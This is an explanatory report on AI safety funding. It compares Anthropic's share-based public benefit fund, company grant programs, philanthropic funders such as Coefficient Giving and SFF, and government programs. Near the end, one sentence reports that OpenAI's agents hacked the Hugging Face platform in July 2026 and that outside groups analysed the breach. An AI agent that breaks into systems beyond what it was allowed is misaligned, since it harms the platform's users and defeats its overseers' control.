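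The fund could not easily sell its whole stake for cash. The stake is nearly as large as the entire public offering, which raised about $81 billion before the underwriters bought extra shares, and selling that many shares quickly would probably push the price down. The fund's shares carry no general vote, but this should not stop it from selling them, because under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) they generally convert to ordinary voting shares when an outside buyer acquires them.

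Anthropic's board may also increase the stake, but does not have to. It can add up to 2% of the company's shares each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price. The first milestone is $124.50 and the second is $186.75. The price must close above a milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, so the first addition could not come before spring 2027.

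#### Why it is not a safety budget

Anthropic has not reserved any of the shares for safety research. In its announcement, it said it does that work inside the company because the results have commercial as well as public value. It wants the fund to support other things, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. Its main example was helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) likewise describes support for nonprofits, communities and research on AI's economic impact.

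That does not rule out safety grants. A nonprofit that tests AI models could qualify for a donation, and 1% of the fund at the offer price would be about $700 million, roughly ten times the highest estimate of the total for the three programs with published awards. But three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or benefit from it, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

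The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, so it has to use its assets for charitable purposes, whereas Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Until the board approves a governance structure, it decides what the fund gives away. Anthropic has set shares aside in the fund but has not yet given them up, and for accounting purposes they do not count as outstanding while the fund holds them. The clearest restriction so far is Anthropic's promise not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

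#### Did stockholders approve it?

Anthropic made its commitment conditional on a stockholder vote, then eight days later reported the contribution as complete without mentioning one. Stockholders probably approved it in that time. Anthropic was still a private company, and the owners of a private company can usually approve such a step in writing, without a public meeting. The company may also have found that it did not need their approval. In either case, the fund already holds the shares, so the missing spending rules matter more than the lack of a recorded vote.

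Anthropic also said that roughly 20% of its stock is dedicated to the public good. The new fund accounts for only 5 percentage points of that. The rest consists of the co-founders' pledges to give away most of their shares and a program that matches employees' donations. Some of those donors may support AI safety research, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the field's next wave of funding to AI companies going public. But that would be giving by individuals, who choose their own recipients.

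### From announcements to totals

Most of these announcements give a date, a purpose and an upper limit, but the five offers are too different in kind for a total to be meaningful.

| Program | Amount announced | Form | Part reserved for AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants (December 2023) | $10 million | Grants and fellowships, including funds for computing | All |
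| Multi-agent safety call (June 2026) | Up to $10 million | Grants | All |
| Thinking Machines' grants (August 2026) | Up to $50,000 per project | Credits | All |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience program (mid-2026) | Over $130 million being finalized | Grants | Not stated |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (October 2026) | 5% of shares, about $70 billion at the offer price | Company shares | None |

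Earlier programs don't provide a standard discount for estimating how much announced money will reach researchers. Well-funded sponsors announced clear figures for both the first People-First pledge and the AI Safety Fund, and readers could not have predicted from the wording that the pledge would move much faster.

A total of cash offered to safety researchers can include up to $20 million for the Fast Grants and the multi-agent call together, though AI companies are paying an unknown share of that. Thinking Machines' credits should be counted separately. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience program should be included once it publishes its grants, and it could easily become the largest safety funder of the group. Anthropic's fund should be excluded until it makes a safety grant.

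## Comparison with other philanthropic funding and with government funding

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to AI safety, about 35 times the AI Safety Fund's original pledge.

### Coefficient Giving

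Coefficient reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover technical research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organizations). AI safety's share of Coefficient's budget is also growing. Alexander Berger (2026), its chief executive, wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so AI safety received about a third. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, about half of it for AI safety.

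*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated from the public grants database that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. It used a narrow definition centered on risks from advanced AI, so part of the apparent jump to $168 million in 2024, a figure from a different source, may come from the difference in definition.

Commitments are also larger than yearly spending, because many grants last several years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers, received $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. The new amount may include money left from the earlier one, so adding the two could count some money twice.

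Coefficient's public grants database is incomplete. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from a platform for funding charitable projects, found $324.3 million in 2025 grants from Coefficient's main AI fund, $27 million less than Coefficient says it committed. By November 2026 the database listed $240.6 million for that year, and several of the largest new grants were missing.

Most of this money is not open to applications, since Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research. The closest match to the company programs was Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research in February 2025, which planned to award about $40 million over five months. That was four times the AI Safety Fund's pledge, a much smaller gap than the one between the yearly totals. This comparison is also more relevant to a researcher who has a proposal but no contacts at Coefficient.

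#### The Resolution grant

In July 2026, Coefficient made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Of this, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The $160 million is therefore a maximum, as are the headline figures for many of the company programs.

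Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical alignment work and to check the theory with experiments. This is expensive because it needs computing as well as researchers, whom Resolution plans to pay well above nonprofit and academic rates. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) put the grant at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit.

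Coefficient took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant. It took 12 days to approve an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician and Fields Medal winner, to set up an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. The AI Safety Fund, with about the same amount of money, took more than two years to announce its second round of awards.

### Two smaller funds

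The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants for Jaan Tallinn, who also backs the AI Safety Fund. Its yearly totals were $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. The 2026 increase came from Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, who joined the main round as a second funder and is paying $29.0 million, nearly half of the round. Tallinn is paying $34.1 million, about what the fund recommended in all of 2025.

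The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes unusually detailed grant lists. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants. About $6.2 million of that had already gone out as fast early grants, and $9.7 million consisted of matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if recipients raise money elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, was due to receive $1.6 million, of which $1.4 million was a matching pledge.

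*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of SFF's 2025 funding, or about $29.5 million, went to AI. Its author assigned each recipient to one or two causes based on the recipient's website. The AI category includes more than research, with recipients such as the AI Policy Institute and a center for AI journalism.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which served individuals and small projects, gave about $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a fund manager explained that other funders now ran large programs for the same kinds of work, and that the fund's host organization found grants to individuals and companies legally awkward. The managers set aside about $2.8 million of the remaining money for existing applicants and other projects, and about $0.9 million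 to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

### Estimates for the whole field

Manifund's bulletin has the most useful recent figures for philanthropy as a whole. Its estimates for individual funders add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Its 2025 estimate for Coefficient includes a second fund for catastrophic risks, and using Coefficient's own figure instead lowers that year's total to about $508 million. Coefficient accounts for around 70% of the 2025 total with either figure.

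The 2026 figure of $1.85 billion is much less reliable. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had announced only that it was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants and had not published a list of them by November 1. It also includes $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, but that is the most Macroscopic plans to give to all its causes, including animal welfare. The table counts some money twice because Coefficient and Moskovitz also give through other funders listed there. However, Manifund left out government programs and several smaller funders. Growth since 2025 is certainly large, but "more than $1 billion" is a safer description of the 2026 total.

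Manifund also runs Trace, a database that combines funders' records, tax filings and recipients' disclosures. *Announcing Trace* gave a total of $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants when the database opened in August 2026. The total had reached $3.5 billion by November. Some of that increase was new giving, but the total also rises when Manifund adds old grants, so it can't be used to measure growth in giving. Manifund warns on its methods page that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that totals for funders that do not report are guesses. It lists individual grants for only 9% of the estimated $47 million from one such funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

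Older estimates are useful mainly for showing how small the field was. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of $9 million for 2017. Its own figures for 2023 total about $80 million from Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. The estimate for academic spending ranges from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on whether ordinary university research on reliable AI counts as safety research.

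### Government funding

Government figures often combine grants to outside researchers with the cost of running an institute. In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million, then about $125 million, for a taskforce that later became UK AISI. This money was mainly for building a government body, and the institute's grants are much smaller. In 2024, it announced an £8.5 million program for research on protecting society from AI risks. The Alignment Project is larger, at £27 million, but UK AISI and its partners share the cost.

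Britain's research agency ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI program in 2024 with £59 million (about US$75 million) to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. ARIA pays outside teams to do its research, so the program is closer to a grant program than to an institute's budget. In 2024, Canada gave its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, for the whole institute, not just its grants.

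The US National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend $20 million on safety research in 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of this, leaving $15 million in public money, or $7.5 million a year. NSF now runs AI Forge with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program funds university research on understanding and controlling AI systems, with awards of about $1.5 million for one year. Abstracts for its second cycle were due by November 6, 2026. Without the number of awards, its total funding can't be compared with the earlier program's.

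*A Genealogy of AI Safety* argues that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. That is plausible for 2023 if institutes' budgets are counted, since the British taskforce alone had more than the $80 million from the three philanthropic funders. It does not hold for grants in 2025 and 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed nearly ten times the Alignment Project's full total, and a good part of that total came from companies and philanthropies.

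### Comparing a year of grants

These totals are yearly, and the comparable figure for the AI Safety Fund's $10 million is at most about $5 million a year, since Manifund reports that the fund distributed most of its money in 2024 and 2025. This is a high estimate because the Frontier Model Forum has published recipients for only about half the money.

Over the same two years, Coefficient committed an average of $260 million a year. The AI Safety Fund's $5 million is about 2% of that and 13% of SFF's yearly average of $38 million, but more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave on average. Coefficient's total includes fieldbuilding and general support for organizations, which the AI Safety Fund does not pay for. Even if only a quarter of Coefficient's money went to comparable research, it would still have given 13 times as much as the AI Safety Fund.

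The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at roughly $1.34 to the pound, the rate OpenAI used for its gift shortly before the awards. UK AISI did not expect to run a similar program in 2026, so the money can reasonably be spread over 2025 and 2026, at $18 million a year. The AI Safety Fund gave a little over a quarter as much. The British taskforce's £100 million is a poorer comparison because it is the cost of a government body rather than a sum of research grants, and using it would make the fund look far smaller.

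The Resolution grant is 16 times the AI Safety Fund's $10 million pledge, and its unconditional part, $108 million, is almost 11 times the pledge. The unconditional part also exceeds the combined maximum of about $66 million for the AI Safety Fund, Schmidt Sciences' first two cohorts (about $20 million) and the Alignment Project (about $36 million). Those programs spread their money over more than 100 projects, so they may have supported a wider range of ideas.

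| Kind of funder | Amount | Period | Quality of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies and philanthropists: AI Safety Fund | $10 million, or about $5 million a year | 2024–2025 | Pledge; recipients published for about half |
| Philanthropy: Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | Funder's own total of commitments |
| Philanthropy: Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion | 2026 | Funder's forecast |
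| Philanthropy: SFF | $34.3 million, about 86% for AI | 2025 | Itemized list; 28% depends on matching donations |
| Philanthropy: Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | 2025 | Grants database |
| Philanthropy: main funders together | $508 million to $566 million | 2025 | Sum of reported figures and guesses |
| Government and partners: Alignment Project | £27 million, or about $18 million a year | 2025–2026 | Upper limit on awards; public share unknown |
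| Government: ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | From 2024 | Launch budget |
| Government: NSF safety program | $15 million after subtracting philanthropic money | 2023–2024 | Planned spending |
| Government: Canadian institute | C$50 million over five years | From 2024 | Budget for the whole institute |

### Are company grants large enough?

Deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have called on major AI companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Grants to outsiders are far below that level. Anthropic's stock market listing raised about $81 billion, roughly 8,000 times the pledge for the AI Safety Fund, which four companies and several philanthropists backed. Resolution similarly argues that AI developers are advancing quickly with far more resources than the people trying to make their systems safe.

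The companies mainly respond that grants are only a small part of their safety spending. Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued that some of this work belongs inside companies. Bengio and Hinton's target concerns total safety spending, so small grants alone can't show that a company misses it. A breakdown of companies' research spending would show whether they meet the target, but the best public figures fall well short of that.

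*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller company, together spent about $32 million on safety in 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is the guessed size of each safety team multiplied by a typical salary, then doubled to cover other costs. That total would be more than six times the AI Safety Fund's yearly grants, which supports the companies' point, but it is less than half of what the three philanthropic funders gave that year. The method probably underestimates computing costs. The companies have also grown enormously since then, so the estimate is a poor guide to their current spending.

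OpenAI came close to disclosing a figure in July 2023, when it promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, but it dissolved the team ten months later.

Companies also provide computing and model access, which can be worth more than their cash. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. At that valuation, the computing averages $50 million a year, ten times the AI Safety Fund's yearly grants. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, launched a $5 million safety fund in September that covers computing costs, researchers' hours and the time of Mercor's own experts.

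More in-house spending would not provide independent checks. Berger told Smith that with companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." Outside groups such as Redwood can provide those checks. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and another outside group to analyze the breach. Berger said such groups would not exist without philanthropy.

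Larger company grants might not produce proportionally more research. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its staff time is the main limit on its giving. The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project both rejected around nine in ten applicants, which suggests that some good proposals go unfunded, but neither has published enough about the rejected proposals to show how many were good. The critics have a strong case that company grants are tiny relative to what the companies could afford, but it is less certain that the field could use ten times as much money well.

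### If AI wealth pays for AI safety

Berger estimated in September 2026 that new wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40 billion a year to American giving, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Berger started from a projection by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the two companies' stock market listings would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that each year gives $37 billion.

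Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, likewise expects the listings to create the world's largest charitable organizations. Anthropic's listing in November met one of the projection's conditions, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. But they have not said how quickly. If donors spent 5% of the assets a year, the minimum generally required of American private foundations, the yearly total would be $18.5 billion. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, gives Ransohoff's own range as $37 billion to $100 billion.

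These figures cover every cause, and the share for AI safety is the biggest unknown. A 1% share of $40 billion would be $400 million a year, more than Coefficient committed in 2025. A 5% share would be $2 billion, more than Manifund expects from all the main funders in 2026. There was little sign of such a shift by mid-2026. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reported that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

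Stan objects that independent scrutiny of AI would become "a derivative of frontier AI valuations." If AI share prices fell, the budgets of the groups that check the companies' work would fall too. A serious AI accident could cause such a fall and cut safety funding when it was most needed. Donors who hold AI shares would also have a financial reason to avoid funding research that might hurt the companies.

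Some funders are trying to limit this dependence. The Astralis Foundation, which plans to direct about $100 million in 2026, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient donates its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the companies its policy work could affect. The practice does not cover shares that its donors own. Smith describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic executives, while Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

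New donors could also make the field more independent by reducing its heavy reliance on one couple's fortune. If many Anthropic employees gave separately, a grantee that lost one funder could turn to others. The employees' wealth would still depend on the same share price, so grantees would be best protected if the employees sold their shares early and invested the proceeds elsewhere.
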